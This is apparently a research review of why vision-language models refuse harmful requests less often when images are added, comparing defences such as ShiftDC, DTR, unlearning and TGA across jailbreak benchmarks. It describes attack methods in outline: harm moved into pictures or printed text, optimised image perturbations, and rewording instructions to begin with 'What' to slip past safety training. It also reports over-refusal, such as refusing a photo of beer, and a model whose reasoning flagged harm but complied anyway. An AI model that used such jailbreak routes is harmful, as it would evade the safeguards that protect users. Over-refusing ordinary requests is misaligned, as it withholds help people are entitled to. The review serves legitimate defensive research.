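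The method needs a caption and an extra pass to record the activations of the captioned request. In the example run in the code that Zou and colleagues released, it first saves the activations of both versions of the request and then corrects layers 10 to 31. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, correcting every layer from the first gave the highest attack success rate among the ranges tested, and starting in the middle layers gave the lowest. Zou and colleagues suspected that a single direction does not yet capture safety well in the early layers. CMRM, by contrast, worked best when it changed all 32 layers.

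### Attack success on five models

Zou and colleagues tested ShiftDC on five VLMs with MM-SafetyBench requests that they had not used to compute the safety direction, and on four of them with FigStep. The table gives attack success rates, and those for MM-SafetyBench are averages over all 13 scenarios.

| Model | Question as text | Generated picture | With ShiftDC | Printed phrase | With ShiftDC | FigStep | With ShiftDC |
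| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 45.4% | 38.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% | 62.4% | 8.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2% | 37.8% | 30.1% | 60.5% | 32.1% | not reported | not reported |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7% | 48.0% | 40.5% | 72.0% | 43.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6% | 43.3% | 37.1% | 69.0% | 41.7% | 28.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 74.4% | 45.4% | 25.3% | 8.4% |

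ShiftDC can only restore refusals that the backbone already has, so the averages understate how well it did where it could be expected to work. In the eight scenarios that the backbone normally refuses, ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average rate for printed phrases from about 53% to 10%. In the other five, which include financial and health advice, the rate fell only from 96% to 88%.

The results for generated pictures count against the claim that images in general weaken refusals. In three of the five models, the attack success rate was lower with the picture than with the original text question, although the preprint describes the pictures' effect as a slight increase. The rate was perhaps lower because, again, many pictures conveyed the harm poorly. The text rates for Qwen-VL are also suspect, because they match those of LLaVA-1.5-7B to one decimal place in all 13 scenarios, although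 the models have different backbones. One column was probably copied from the other by mistake.

The scoring is also loose. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "However", "avoid", "illegal" and "responsible". A guide to phishing that advised the user to avoid spelling mistakes would count as safe. This may partly explain why they measured a FigStep rate of 62% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, when Zong and colleagues had measured 90%. It is odd, though, that the rates for health and financial advice are close to 100%, since ordinary advice is full of such words.

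ShiftDC also worked better than its derivation suggests. If it gives each request the same safety coordinate as the captioned version, it should lead to about as many refusals as the caption does. The preprint includes a method close to the captioned version, a variant of Gou and colleagues' ECSO that replaces every image with a caption. ShiftDC had a lower attack success rate than this variant for all five models and all three kinds of image, by 0.7 to 9.4 points.

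Some of these gaps are too small to trust with a keyword judge, but their consistency needs an explanation. Perhaps the model refuses more readily when it has both the restored safety coordinate and the picture. Or the corrections may build up from layer to layer, as they may in CMRM. Subtracting the saved $(3, 0)$ at two layers in a row would move the example request to $(-5, 4)$, further into the harmful region than the captioned text was. In that case, ShiftDC would do more than undo the image's effect.

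### Usefulness and false alarms

ShiftDC had little effect on performance on ordinary tasks in these experiments. Zou and colleagues tested four of the models on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, and MM-Vet, which asks for open-ended answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the perception part of MME stayed at 1507.4, and its MM-Vet score went from 30.5 to 30.4. The largest drop on MM-Vet was 1.2 points, for Qwen-VL-7B. Replacing every image with a caption lowered the MM-Vet scores by 3 to 11 points, as one would expect if captions lose visual detail. That comparison is unfair to the original ECSO, which does not caption every image.

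To check whether the correction changed how models judge safety, the researchers asked each model to answer yes or no to whether a request was harmful. After ShiftDC, accuracy on image inputs rose to about the level for text. The share of ordinary image questions that models wrongly called harmful rose by at most 1.6 percentage points, but these questions had no alarming words or pictures, so they were an easy test for over-refusal. The test also measured the models' judgements rather than how often they refused.

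The safety direction may explain why warnings in the prompt can cause over-refusal. The AdaShield defence adds an instruction to examine the image and the request carefully before answering. Zou and colleagues found that this instruction moved activations towards the harmful side in most layers, for both harmless and harmful requests. A harmless request close to the boundary could easily end up on the harmful side.

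### A test by another group

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared ShiftDC with their own defence, Dynamic Token Reweighting (DTR), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*. This gave them an interest in the outcome, but they used GPT-4o as the judge, which avoids the problems of the keyword list. The table gives some of their attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Attack | No defence | ShiftDC | DTR |
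| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MM-SafetyBench, printed phrase | 75.5% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| HADES, generated picture | 41.7% | 18.1% | 4.7% |
| HADES, generated picture and optimised perturbation | 75.3% | 61.3% | 2.4% |
| HADES, the same with printed words | 80.8% | 32.4% | 9.1% |
| JailBreakV, blank image | 47.3% | 29.1% | 7.3% |

ShiftDC's large effect on printed phrases therefore remains under a different judge. It did worst against generated pictures with an optimised perturbation and better when the picture also contained printed words. The captions may explain this, since a model can copy printed words into a caption but may describe a perturbed picture badly. Jiang, Liang and colleagues make a similar criticism of captions in general. On LLaVA with a Llama 2 backbone, they also found that ShiftDC reduced usefulness more than Zou and colleagues had reported for the models they tested. It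 lowered the recognition score on MM-Vet from 50.3 to 44.7 and nearly tripled the average response time, from 3.65 to 10.66 seconds.

Yin and colleagues' audit does not test ShiftDC itself, because its "ShiftDC-like" method contrasts the shifts from jailbreak images with those from harmless images, instead of using a direction computed from text as ShiftDC does.

### Changing the visual tokens instead

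DTR uses the same kind of safety direction but measures the shift by its projection, not its cosine:

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\big(\mathbf{h}(I,T) - \mathbf{h}(C,T)\big)\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\|\mathbf{s}\|}$$

In the worked example, the projection is 3 for the shift of $(3, 4)$ and 1.5 for the shift half as long. It therefore keeps the information about distance that the cosine loses.

To avoid captions, Jiang, Liang and colleagues ask how far the activation could move back towards the harmful side if some visual tokens counted for less. DTR gives each visual token a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

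$$\frac{\mathbf{h}(\alpha \odot I,\,T)\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\|\mathbf{s}\|} + \lambda\,\big\|\mathbf{h}(I,T) - \mathbf{h}(\alpha \odot I,\,T)\big\|$$

Here $\alpha \odot I$ multiplies each visual token by its weight. Lowering the first term moves the activation towards harmful requests, while the second term penalises large changes. Only a few steps are needed, about four in the paper's tests. DTR then drops the visual tokens with the lowest weights.

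Reweighting moved the activations much further towards the harmful side on 100 harmful requests from HADES than on 100 ordinary questions from MM-Vet. Jiang, Liang and colleagues infer that reweighting can reverse the shift away from refusal caused by an attack, and that harmless requests have no such shift. A simpler possible explanation is that weakening the image gives the harmful words in the prompt more influence, and the ordinary questions contain no such words.

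They also removed different groups of visual tokens to see what each contributed. Removing tokens to which DTR had given low weights brought back explicit refusals. Removing tokens with high weights tended to produce harmless answers without a refusal, apparently because the model could no longer identify the subject of the request. Weakening an image can therefore lower the attack success rate in two ways, but only the return of refusals is evidence that the image had been suppressing them.

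Jiang, Liang and colleagues cite the 47.3% rate for blank images as an example of the shift that even an empty image causes. Like the original JailBreakV results, however, this figure has no text-only rate for comparison. Because the benchmark's jailbreak prompts also work well as plain text, removing the image would probably leave the rate well above the 7.3% measured after DTR. DTR can push an activation past the point where the text alone would have put it, so its success does not show how much of the original failure the image caused.

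### When the refusal signal appears

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, looked at the layers at which models begin to produce a refusal. They converted the last token's activation at each layer into a score for every word in the vocabulary, using the matrix that normally turns the final layer's activation into a next word. They measured the cosine similarity between these scores and a vector that marks refusal words such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "illegal". A high value means the activation at that layer already points towards a refusal.

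The researchers compared direct harmful requests with indirect ones, whose wording hides the aim, and tested both with and without generated images. The signal was weaker for indirect requests and peaked in later layers. Adding a generated image to an indirect request delayed the peak further, and later peaks were associated with higher attack success rates. They proposed that the model first has to turn the image into something like words, which leaves fewer layers for developing a refusal.

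But direct requests kept a strong signal even with a matching image, so the delay depended on the phrasing as well as the image. The simplest version of the activation-shift account, in which any image pushes any request far enough towards the safe side to matter, does not explain this well. The account fits better if the size of the shift varies and direct requests start further from the boundary.

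Jiang, Gao and colleagues also used the signal to detect attacks. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, their detector separated MM-SafetyBench attacks from MM-Vet questions with an AUROC of 0.997, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. By contrast, Zou and colleagues found that probes on image inputs were 65% accurate. The two tests used different harmless questions, and the detector might have partly picked up MM-SafetyBench's stock phrasing, such as requests to list steps for an activity shown in the image. If phrasing doesn't explain the result, the activations still contained enough information to recognise most of these attacks.

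## 2024 to 2026: training experiments that test the explanations

CMRM and ShiftDC changed activations in finished models, so they could not show which part of the training had caused the problem. Other experiments changed the training. Of the three explanations, only the one based on forgetting firmly predicts that extra text-only safety training will restore refusals of harmful images.

### Unlearning harmful answers from text

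Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and on a version of LLaVA-1.6 built on Mistral-7B. They used unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving certain answers. Their loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell(x_h, y_h) + \ell(x_h, y_r) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(x_n)\,\|\,p(x_n)\big)$$

Here $\ell(x, y)$ is the standard training loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to answer $y$ given input $x$. The first term has a minus sign, so training makes a harmful answer $y_h$ to a harmful request $x_h$ less likely. The second term makes a refusal $y_r$ of the same request more likely. The third penalises differences between the current model's predictions $p$ and the original model's predictions $p_0$ on ordinary inputs $x_n$. For the phishing request, the model becomes less likely to write the e-mail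 and more likely to write "I cannot assist with this", while its answers to ordinary questions should barely change.

The text-only version took its harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions with safer and less safe answers. For comparison, the researchers ran the same unlearning on FigStep's pictures of printed requests, and ordinary fine-tuning on either FigStep or JailBreakV. In every version, they trained only the backbone and froze the image encoder and projector. They tested the models on Jailbreak in Pieces, which pairs harmless text with altered images that carry the harm, and on a subset of JailBreakV. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, judged by Llama Guard.

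| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV subset | Harmful text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 75.7% | 37.5% | 16.2% |
| unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| unlearning, FigStep | 28.5% | 21.0% | 11.1% |
| fine-tuning, FigStep | 61.1% | 38.2% | 15.1% |
| fine-tuning, JailBreakV | 7.9% | 6.8% | 9.8% |

Text-only unlearning reduced the success rates of both image attacks to below 8%, and scoring with a keyword judge produced similar figures. The rates fell to about 2% on LLaVA-1.6. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed at about 68%, so the model had not learned to refuse whenever an image was present.

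Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that multimodal data brought no benefit over text. Their comparison doesn't support this, because the text and image datasets also differed in content. FigStep uses a single format, and the researchers blamed its narrow coverage for the weaker result. Fine-tuning on the more varied JailBreakV did about as well as text-only unlearning, although its test data came from the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage. The researchers did not run unlearning on JailBreakV. They also did not run the fair test, which would have used the same harmful requests once as text and once as images.

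The success of text-only unlearning is still a problem for the missing-data account, which predicted little benefit. The two may be compatible if unlearning acts on the answer as well as the request. A phishing e-mail is text whether or not the request included a photograph, so training that makes the model less likely to write one could protect against image attacks even when the model doesn't recognise the harm in the image. In that case, unlearning could succeed even if safety data was missing.

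### The same method on other models

In July 2026, Balaji and colleagues repeated the text-only experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, using the same loss and requests from the same dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The three models pass images to the backbone differently. LLaVA feeds in hundreds of visual tokens, InstructBLIP first compresses the image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS adds layers through which the backbone attends to image features. Text-only unlearning reduced the attack success rate on FigStep to below 5% for all three.

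The paper is therefore weaker evidence against transfer than it may seem. Its statement that safety interventions in one modality "do not automatically generalize to the other" summarises earlier research. Its own FigStep result agrees with that of Chakraborty and colleagues, and limits to transfer appeared only in two further tests.

One test used about 90 new pictures of written requests in 11 styles, including role play, other languages and disguised wording. After text-only unlearning, Llama Guard 4 classified 16% of LLaVA's answers as unsafe, 19% of InstructBLIP's and 39% of IDEFICS's. A keyword check classified 58% to 69% of the answers as successful attacks. Balaji and colleagues take this to mean that most of the unlearned behaviour had returned.

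However, the comparison omits the rates for these pictures before unlearning and typed versions of the same requests. Role play and disguised wording also weaken refusals of text, so the pictures may not be responsible. The size of the failure is also uncertain because both automated judges made errors. Human annotators found that Llama Guard missed 74% of the unsafe answers that models gave after unlearning, while the keyword judge counted many incoherent answers as harmful. The published percentages also fit a set of 104 pictures better than one of 90.

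The other test reversed the direction, training the models to unlearn harmful answers to JailBreakV's image attacks and then asking them 72 text questions on the same topics. By the keyword judge, all three models answered less than 1% of the image attacks after unlearning. The share of text questions answered fell only from 74% to 40% for LLaVA, but from 95% to 3% for InstructBLIP and from 100% to 32% for IDEFICS. Some of the text questions are mild, such as one about the materials needed for controlled demolitions in mining, and answering those is not clearly a failure. By Llama Guard's count, the rates after unlearning were 14% for LLaVA, 3% for InstructBLIP and 10% for IDEFICS.

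Balaji and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model connects images with the backbone. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in their image encoders and training data. The researchers then restricted unlearning to the parts of the backbone with the most influence on the other kind of input. For LLaVA, this lowered the rate measured by Llama Guard on the text questions to 1.4%, but the rate measured by keywords rose slightly, to 43%. They attribute the gap to incoherent answers that contain no refusal phrase.

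The same study tested whether text-only unlearning changes the activations of image inputs. It used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations and equals 1 when the inputs have the same relations to one another in both. For harmful images in LLaVA, CKA between the activations before and after unlearning was 0.95, although the attack success rate had fallen from 86% to 1%. Balaji and colleagues infer that unlearning moved the boundary between refusing and answering but barely changed the activations.

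If so, refusals can be restored under the activation-shift account either by moving activations back into the region where the backbone refuses, as CMRM does, or by enlarging that region. But CKA can't distinguish these changes here, because it subtracts each set's average activation before comparing the sets. If unlearning had moved every activation by the same vector towards refusal, CKA would still be 1.

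### Why text-only training gives conflicting results

Ordinary fine-tuning on text has had mixed results against image attacks. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three VLMs fine-tuned on SafeRLHF data. The benefit was large in one model, moderate in another and small in the third. The table compares these results with those of the other studies.

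| Study | Model | Text-only training | Image attack | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | fine-tuning | FigStep | 90.4% | 87.0% |
| Ding and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | fine-tuning | FigStep | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | fine-tuning | FigStep | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | InternVL2.5-8B | fine-tuning | FigStep | 38.8% | 30.6% |
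| Lee and colleagues | VLM built on Tulu-2 | preference training | three benchmarks | 95.4% | 90.8% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | unlearning | Jailbreak in Pieces | 75.7% | 7.5% |
| Balaji and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | unlearning | FigStep | 86% | 1% |

Unlearning worked both times, but it can't be the only method that carries over, since fine-tuning did almost as well on LLaVA-1.5-13B. The large reductions all came from training on SafeRLHF requests, but InternVL2.5's small one did too, so the choice of dataset doesn't fully explain the results either. Zong and colleagues used a smaller LLaVA and a keyword judge, while Ding and colleagues used Llama Guard 3. These differences probably explain part of the gap in starting rates, but they are unlikely to explain why the rate fell 46 points in one study and 3 in the other.

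No two studies with conflicting results used the same model, data and training method, so the table shows at most that text-only safety training can extend to images but often doesn't. That is enough to reject a strict version of the missing-data account, in which a model can refuse harmful images only after safety training that includes images.

The order of training may also matter. In all these studies, the extra safety training came after the backbone had learned to relate visual tokens to words, whereas Vicuna's original training came before. Changing how such a backbone handles the idea of a bomb could affect how it responds to both the word and a picture of one.

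### Training images to resemble text

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, changed the vision training instead. They tested whether a backbone's refusals would extend to images if it represented each image much as it represents a caption. Their training data contained no examples of refusing an image, so under the narrow missing-data account, the training should not improve refusals on images.

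The experiment began with 20,531 photographs of weapons, blood, pornography, insulting gestures, alcohol and cigarettes. Models had to describe the toxic content of either a photograph or its caption, and a judge model decided whether the answer was toxic. Finished VLMs resisted the captions about as often as their original backbones did. LLaVA-1.6 resisted 51.9% of the time for captions about guns, and its backbone, Mistral-7B, resisted 52.5% of the time. For photographs of guns, LLaVA-1.6 resisted only 2.0% of the time. The similar results on captions are further evidence against the forgetting explanation, at least for this kind of request.

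To find where refusals arise, the researchers scored words at each layer, as *HiddenDetect* later did, and looked for the first layer at which a word such as "sorry" gained the most. Refusals of text fell more when they stopped the last position from attending to the toxic words in those layers than in other layers. However, the prompt told the model to begin with "Sorry" if the input was toxic, so the method may have located instruction-following as much as refusal.

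In the same layers, the average activation over an image's positions was not very similar to the average over its caption. Adding the caption's average to every image position raised refusals, but it also added information from the caption's harmful words, which is the same confound as in Gou and colleagues' captions.

Their training method, Text-Guided Alignment (TGA), tries to build the similarity in. For every training image, it uses a caption that another model has written and a related text that a search retrieves from a database. The backbone first processes the caption alone, which provides a target. It then processes the retrieved text, the image and the instruction together. At each layer, with $\bar{\mathbf{I}}$, $\bar{\mathbf{C}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{R}}$ for the average activations of the image, the caption and the retrieved text, the training adds the loss

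$$-\cos(\bar{\mathbf{I}}, \bar{\mathbf{C}}) + \log\Big[1 + e^{-\left(\cos(\bar{\mathbf{I}}, \bar{\mathbf{C}}) - \cos(\bar{\mathbf{R}}, \bar{\mathbf{C}})\right)}\Big]$$

The first term of the loss falls as the image becomes more similar to the caption. The second falls as the image's similarity to the caption increases relative to the retrieved text's, so that the image does not merely copy that text. Suppose the retrieved text has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the caption. If the image's cosine similarity with the caption is 0.3, the loss is $-0.3 + 0.85 = 0.55$. If it rises to 0.8, the loss falls to $-0.8 + 0.60 = -0.20$.

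The table shows how often the models avoided a toxic answer. The fourth column is for a VLM that the researchers built in the ordinary way from a language model that had extra safety training on text.

| Topic | Mistral-7B, captions | LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral), images | Safety-tuned backbone, images | TGA (Mistral), images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pornography | 27.5% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| Blood | 12.3% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
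| Insulting gestures | 43.2% | 0.8% | 10.2% | 22.7% |
| Alcohol | 32.5% | 0.3% | 9.3% | 17.9% |
| Cigarettes | 22.6% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Guns | 52.5% | 2.0% | 10.9% | 30.8% |
| Knives | 45.9% | 1.2% | 8.0% | 29.4% |

TGA's rates for images were between 53% and 77% of the backbone's rates for captions. They were still low, partly because Mistral itself resisted few of the captions. TGA resisted only 17% of FigStep's attacks. The safety-tuned backbone did better than LLaVA-1.6 but much worse than TGA, so strengthening text refusals before vision training helped only a little. This fits the idea that the order of training matters, though a proper test would apply the same safety data to the same model before and after vision training.

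The measure is questionable. In one example, Xu and colleagues present TGA's refusal to describe a photograph of a man drinking beer as a success, but most users would call it over-refusal. TGA kept its scores on general vision benchmarks, but these contain few pictures that might lead a cautious model to refuse.

Three other details complicate the comparison. TGA receives a retrieved text with each image even during testing, although in an ablation it still beat LLaVA-1.5 without one, and giving such texts to LLaVA-1.5 helped little. The database also included 5,000 toxic texts, which were not refusals but may have helped the model connect harmful images with harmful words. Finally, Xu and colleagues report that TGA beats text-only unlearning, but the baseline they name is the FigStep version, which was much weaker than the text-only version in the original study.

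Even with these reservations, TGA made models refuse more images without training on examples of refusing images, so such examples are not strictly necessary. This favours the activation-shift account over the narrow missing-data account. It also fits the broad missing-data account, since an image that resembles text inside the model is closer to what safety training covered. CMRM and ShiftDC correct the last-token activation, but TGA aligns activations at the image's positions, and its paper doesn't report what happened to the last-token activation.

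### What models learn from multimodal safety data

All the explanations predict that safety training with images will restore refusals, and training on VLGuard did restore them. Researchers later studied what the models had learned from this training.

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on VLGuard and tested them on MSSBench, which pairs the same question with one picture that makes it safe to answer and another that makes it unsafe. In the safe cases, they replaced the picture with a white image or removed it. The table gives the share of these safe questions that the models refused.

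| Model after VLGuard | Question alone | With a white image | With the matching picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.62% | 42.15% | 32.57% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 37.95% | 48.65% | 42.50% |

A white image made these models refuse more, whereas it had made LLaVA-1.5 refuse less. Researchers later found a similar reversal in deployed models. The broad missing-data account explains this well. LLaVA's vision training had paired images almost entirely with helpful answers, while VLGuard paired many images with answers that began "I'm sorry". In each case, adding an image made the model more likely to give the kind of answer that had accompanied images in training. The activation-shift account could also explain the reversal if training on VLGuard had reversed the shift, but Ding and colleagues did not measure activations.

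InternVL2.5 already refused 38% of the questions without any image, so the white image raised its refusal rate by only 11 points, to nearly 50%, compared with a 25-point rise for Qwen2-VL. Some of the counted refusals may also have been reasonable objections that the picture was blank. Refusal rates with the white image before VLGuard training would have settled this, but the paper gives only the results with matching pictures, where both models answered about 99% of the safe questions correctly.

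In Ding and colleagues' tests, training on VLGuard made Qwen2-VL much more cautious, but also somewhat better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones. If a model refused without regard to the situation, its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases would add up to about 100%. Qwen2-VL's total was 104% before training and 126% after, when it was right on 64% of the safe cases and 62% of the unsafe ones. Ding and colleagues also argue that the trained models did not recognise harmful intent and merely refused most images, which seems too strong given these results.

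The form of the training answers also mattered. When the researchers replaced VLGuard's short refusals with answers that first explain why the request is unsafe, InternVL2.5's accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on safe cases but fell from 60% to 35% on unsafe ones. The sum of the two accuracies hardly changed, so the model was about as good at telling safe cases from unsafe ones but less inclined to refuse. The model's attack success rate on FigStep was still only 0.6%.

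LLaVA-1.5-13B responded differently to the same data. After VLGuard training, it still answered at least 95% of the safe cases correctly and no more than 10% of the unsafe ones. VLGuard therefore doesn't always cause heavy over-refusal, and a finding about Qwen2-VL can't be assumed to hold for LLaVA.

### A shortcut in the wording

Models can also pass a multimodal safety test by relying on the text. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the opening words of VLGuard's instructions. More than 80% of the safe instructions began with "what", and "share" occurred only in unsafe ones. A model could therefore do well on the training data by using the first word.

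They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B after VLGuard training by rewriting unsafe instructions to begin with "What". The attack success rate rose from almost zero to 29% with one rewriting, and to more than 50% when only one of three attempts had to succeed. With more attempts it approached 90%. Rewritten instructions that did not begin with "What" remained ineffective, so rewording alone was not responsible. Putting "Share" at the start of a harmless question often led the model to refuse it.

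This makes VLGuard's near-zero attack success rates less informative about why refusals had failed. The dataset was meant to teach the model the missing link between images and refusal, but the model partly learned to link certain words with refusal. The FigStep results don't rule this out, even though the pictures were new to the model. FigStep's standard instruction isn't a question with "what", so a model that treats "what" as a sign of safety and other wording as unsafe would refuse it.

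Chen and colleagues propose unlearning as an alternative because it doesn't train the model to attach a refusal to each unsafe request. They report that it lowered attack success rates by up to 60% and unnecessary refusals by more than 84%. This supports the earlier finding that unlearning generalises better than fine-tuning on the same data. But these results concern robustness to changes in wording, and Balaji and colleagues found unlearning fragile when both the wording and its visual form changed.

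### Safety data that move the activations

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, October 2026) measured refusals and activations before and after safety training, so it can help show how the missing-data and activation-shift explanations might fit together. It studied VLMs that can answer by marking a point or a box on an image, which can itself be dangerous if a robot or a computer agent acts on the answer. The researchers built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair used the same image and question, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a location.

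Five models refused harmful requests far less often when asked to answer with a location instead of words. For requests involving direct harm, they refused an average of 63% when asked to answer in words and 19% when asked for a location. The average rates were 76% and 17% for questions that invite stereotypes about people in a picture, and 44% and 13% for physical dangers around robots. A difference remained even when the models were instructed to refuse harmful requests.

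The experiment tests whether refusals learned for one form of answer fail to extend to a form that safety training never covered. This is the same kind of explanation, applied to outputs instead of inputs. Both versions included an image, so the experiment doesn't test whether images weaken refusals.

To test this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on different data mixtures. The table gives the model's refusal rates for harmful requests involving direct harm, stereotypes and robot dangers, in that order.

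| Safety data | Requests for a location | Requests for words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 9.7%, 15.0%, 4.9% | 78.0%, 88.8%, 45.7% |
| answers in words only | 1.8%, 0.0%, 3.0% | 86.5%, 88.3%, 63.4% |
| locations only | 94.2%, 91.7%, 71.3% | 95.6%, 96.3%, 84.8% |
| both | 96.5%, 92.8%, 68.9% | 92.9%, 93.0%, 79.9% |

Training on safety data with answers in words did not make the model refuse more requests for a location, as a missing-data explanation predicts. Training on safety data about locations did make it refuse much more often in words, perhaps because it could already refuse that way. However, the first mixture had only 20 refusals and the second had 100, which confounds the comparison. The first also included 1,548 ordinary examples of locating objects and no refusals to do so. This may have taught the model always to give a location, which would explain why its refusal rates fell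 below those of the untrained model. After training on locations only, the model also refused 55% of the harmless but risky-looking requests in a separate test, compared with 15% before training and 25% with the full mixture.

Shayegani and colleagues then measured where the last-token activation lay between harmless and harmful text. With $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ for the average activations of harmless and harmful text requests, the position of an activation $\mathbf{h}$ is

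$$P = \frac{(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0)\cdot(\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0)}{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0\|^2}$$

so the harmless average is at 0 and the harmful average at 1. In the two-number example from the beginning, where the averages were $(1, 1)$ and $(4, 5)$, the phishing request with the photograph at $(2, 2)$ has the position $7/25 = 0.28$. As text alone, at $(5, 5)$, it has the position 1.12.

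The table shows the average positions of location requests in the middle and upper layers. "Plain" training taught the models to refuse in ordinary sentences. "Placeholder" training taught them to keep the usual location format but fill in meaningless coordinates and state the refusal in a text field.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VisionReasoner-7B | none | 0.08 | 0.04 |
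| VisionReasoner-7B | plain | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| VisionReasoner-7B | placeholder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | plain | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | placeholder | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Before training, harmful requests for a location lay close to harmless text, and the models complied with most of them. Training on 120 to 300 refusal examples, mixed with ordinary data, moved the harmful requests much further than the harmless ones. With plain training, VisionReasoner's average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 3% to 93%, and it refused at most 3% of the harmless requests for a location.

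Here the missing-data and activation-shift accounts may describe two stages of the same failure. Without examples of refusing some kind of request, the model's activations for harmful requests of that kind may stay near those for harmless ones, so the model complies. The researchers froze the image encoder and projector, so training changed only how the backbone processed the visual tokens. In these models at least, refusals recovered without the visual tokens becoming more like word vectors.

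The measurements are still correlations. As in the plots of Liu and colleagues, the activations may have moved only because the model was about to give a different answer. The placeholder results reduce this problem somewhat. After that training, refusals and ordinary answers open in the same format, but activations for harmful requests still moved about three times as far as those for harmless ones. The movement therefore probably reflects more than a difference in the first word.

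However, the position of a model's activations doesn't alone determine how often it refuses. Qwen3-VL refused more often after placeholder training than after plain training (93.5% against 86.1%), although its activations for harmful requests shifted less. The placeholder version had more examples of refusals, which may explain its higher refusal rate but not the smaller shift. To show that the shift causes the refusals, the researchers would have to undo it in the trained models and see whether they comply with harmful requests again.

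VisionReasoner also writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the requests involving stereotypes, the untrained model's reasoning supported refusal in 64.5% of cases, but its final answer marked a person or group in more than 99%. It had apparently detected the problem in most of these requests and complied anyway. For direct harm and robot dangers, its reasoning supported refusal in only 12.5% and 3.0% of cases.

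## March 2026: failing to see harm or failing to refuse

Zou and colleagues had described refusals as weakening because an image makes the backbone represent a harmful request as safer than it is. In March 2026, Wei and colleagues, at Tongji University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued that VLMs usually recognise the harm and answer anyway. They call the first view the "safety perception failure" hypothesis and their own the "recognize-but-fail-to-refuse" hypothesis. Both are versions of the activation-shift account, but in the first the image moves a harmful request in among the harmless ones, while in the second it moves the request into a separate region where the model still represents the harm but doesn't refuse.

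### Keeping the harm in the text

The disagreement starts with the test inputs. Zou and colleagues used implicitly harmful ones, where the text is neutral and the harmful content is in the image. For example, a request to demonstrate how to hack into personal devices becomes a request to demonstrate "this activity" beside a picture of hacking. Wei and colleagues' objection to moving the harm into an image applies here. The model may answer because the text no longer contains harmful words, or because it can't tell from the picture what "this activity" is. So an activation that looks harmless may mean only that the model didn't understand the request.

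The objection applies directly to Zou and colleagues' probes, because only the captioned inputs named the harm in the prompt. Wei and colleagues make the same criticism of *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, but it fits that paper less well. The paper's plots compared safe and unsafe instructions paired with the same harmless image, so any harm was in the text.

To avoid both problems, the researchers mostly studied explicitly harmful inputs, in which the text states the harm and an image is added. They paired every request in HADES and MM-SafetyBench separately with a generated image, an image of the harmful keyword in print, and an image combining the two, which gave 7,290 harmful inputs. For comparison, they took 3,000 harmless inputs from LLaVA-Instruct. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and the larger InternVL-Chat-19B.

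### Three groups of activations

The researchers sorted the harmful inputs by whether the model refused or answered them and recorded the last-token activation at each layer. In a PCA plot of layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmless inputs, refused harmful inputs and answered harmful inputs formed three groups. The first axis separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the second separated refused inputs from answered ones. Linear probes trained to tell the three groups apart did so almost perfectly in the middle and later layers.

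When the models answered harmful requests that came with an image, their activations did not lie among those for harmless requests. The activations should have been there if the image had made the requests look harmless, so Wei and colleagues conclude that the models had recognised the harm.

The harmless inputs come from a different dataset, which weakens this conclusion. LLaVA-Instruct consists of ordinary questions about photographs, whereas the harmful inputs come with generated or printed pictures and many ask for instructions. A probe could separate the two by style, topic or type of image even if the model did not represent harm. A harder comparison would have paired harmless requests containing alarming words with the kinds of picture used in the harmful inputs.

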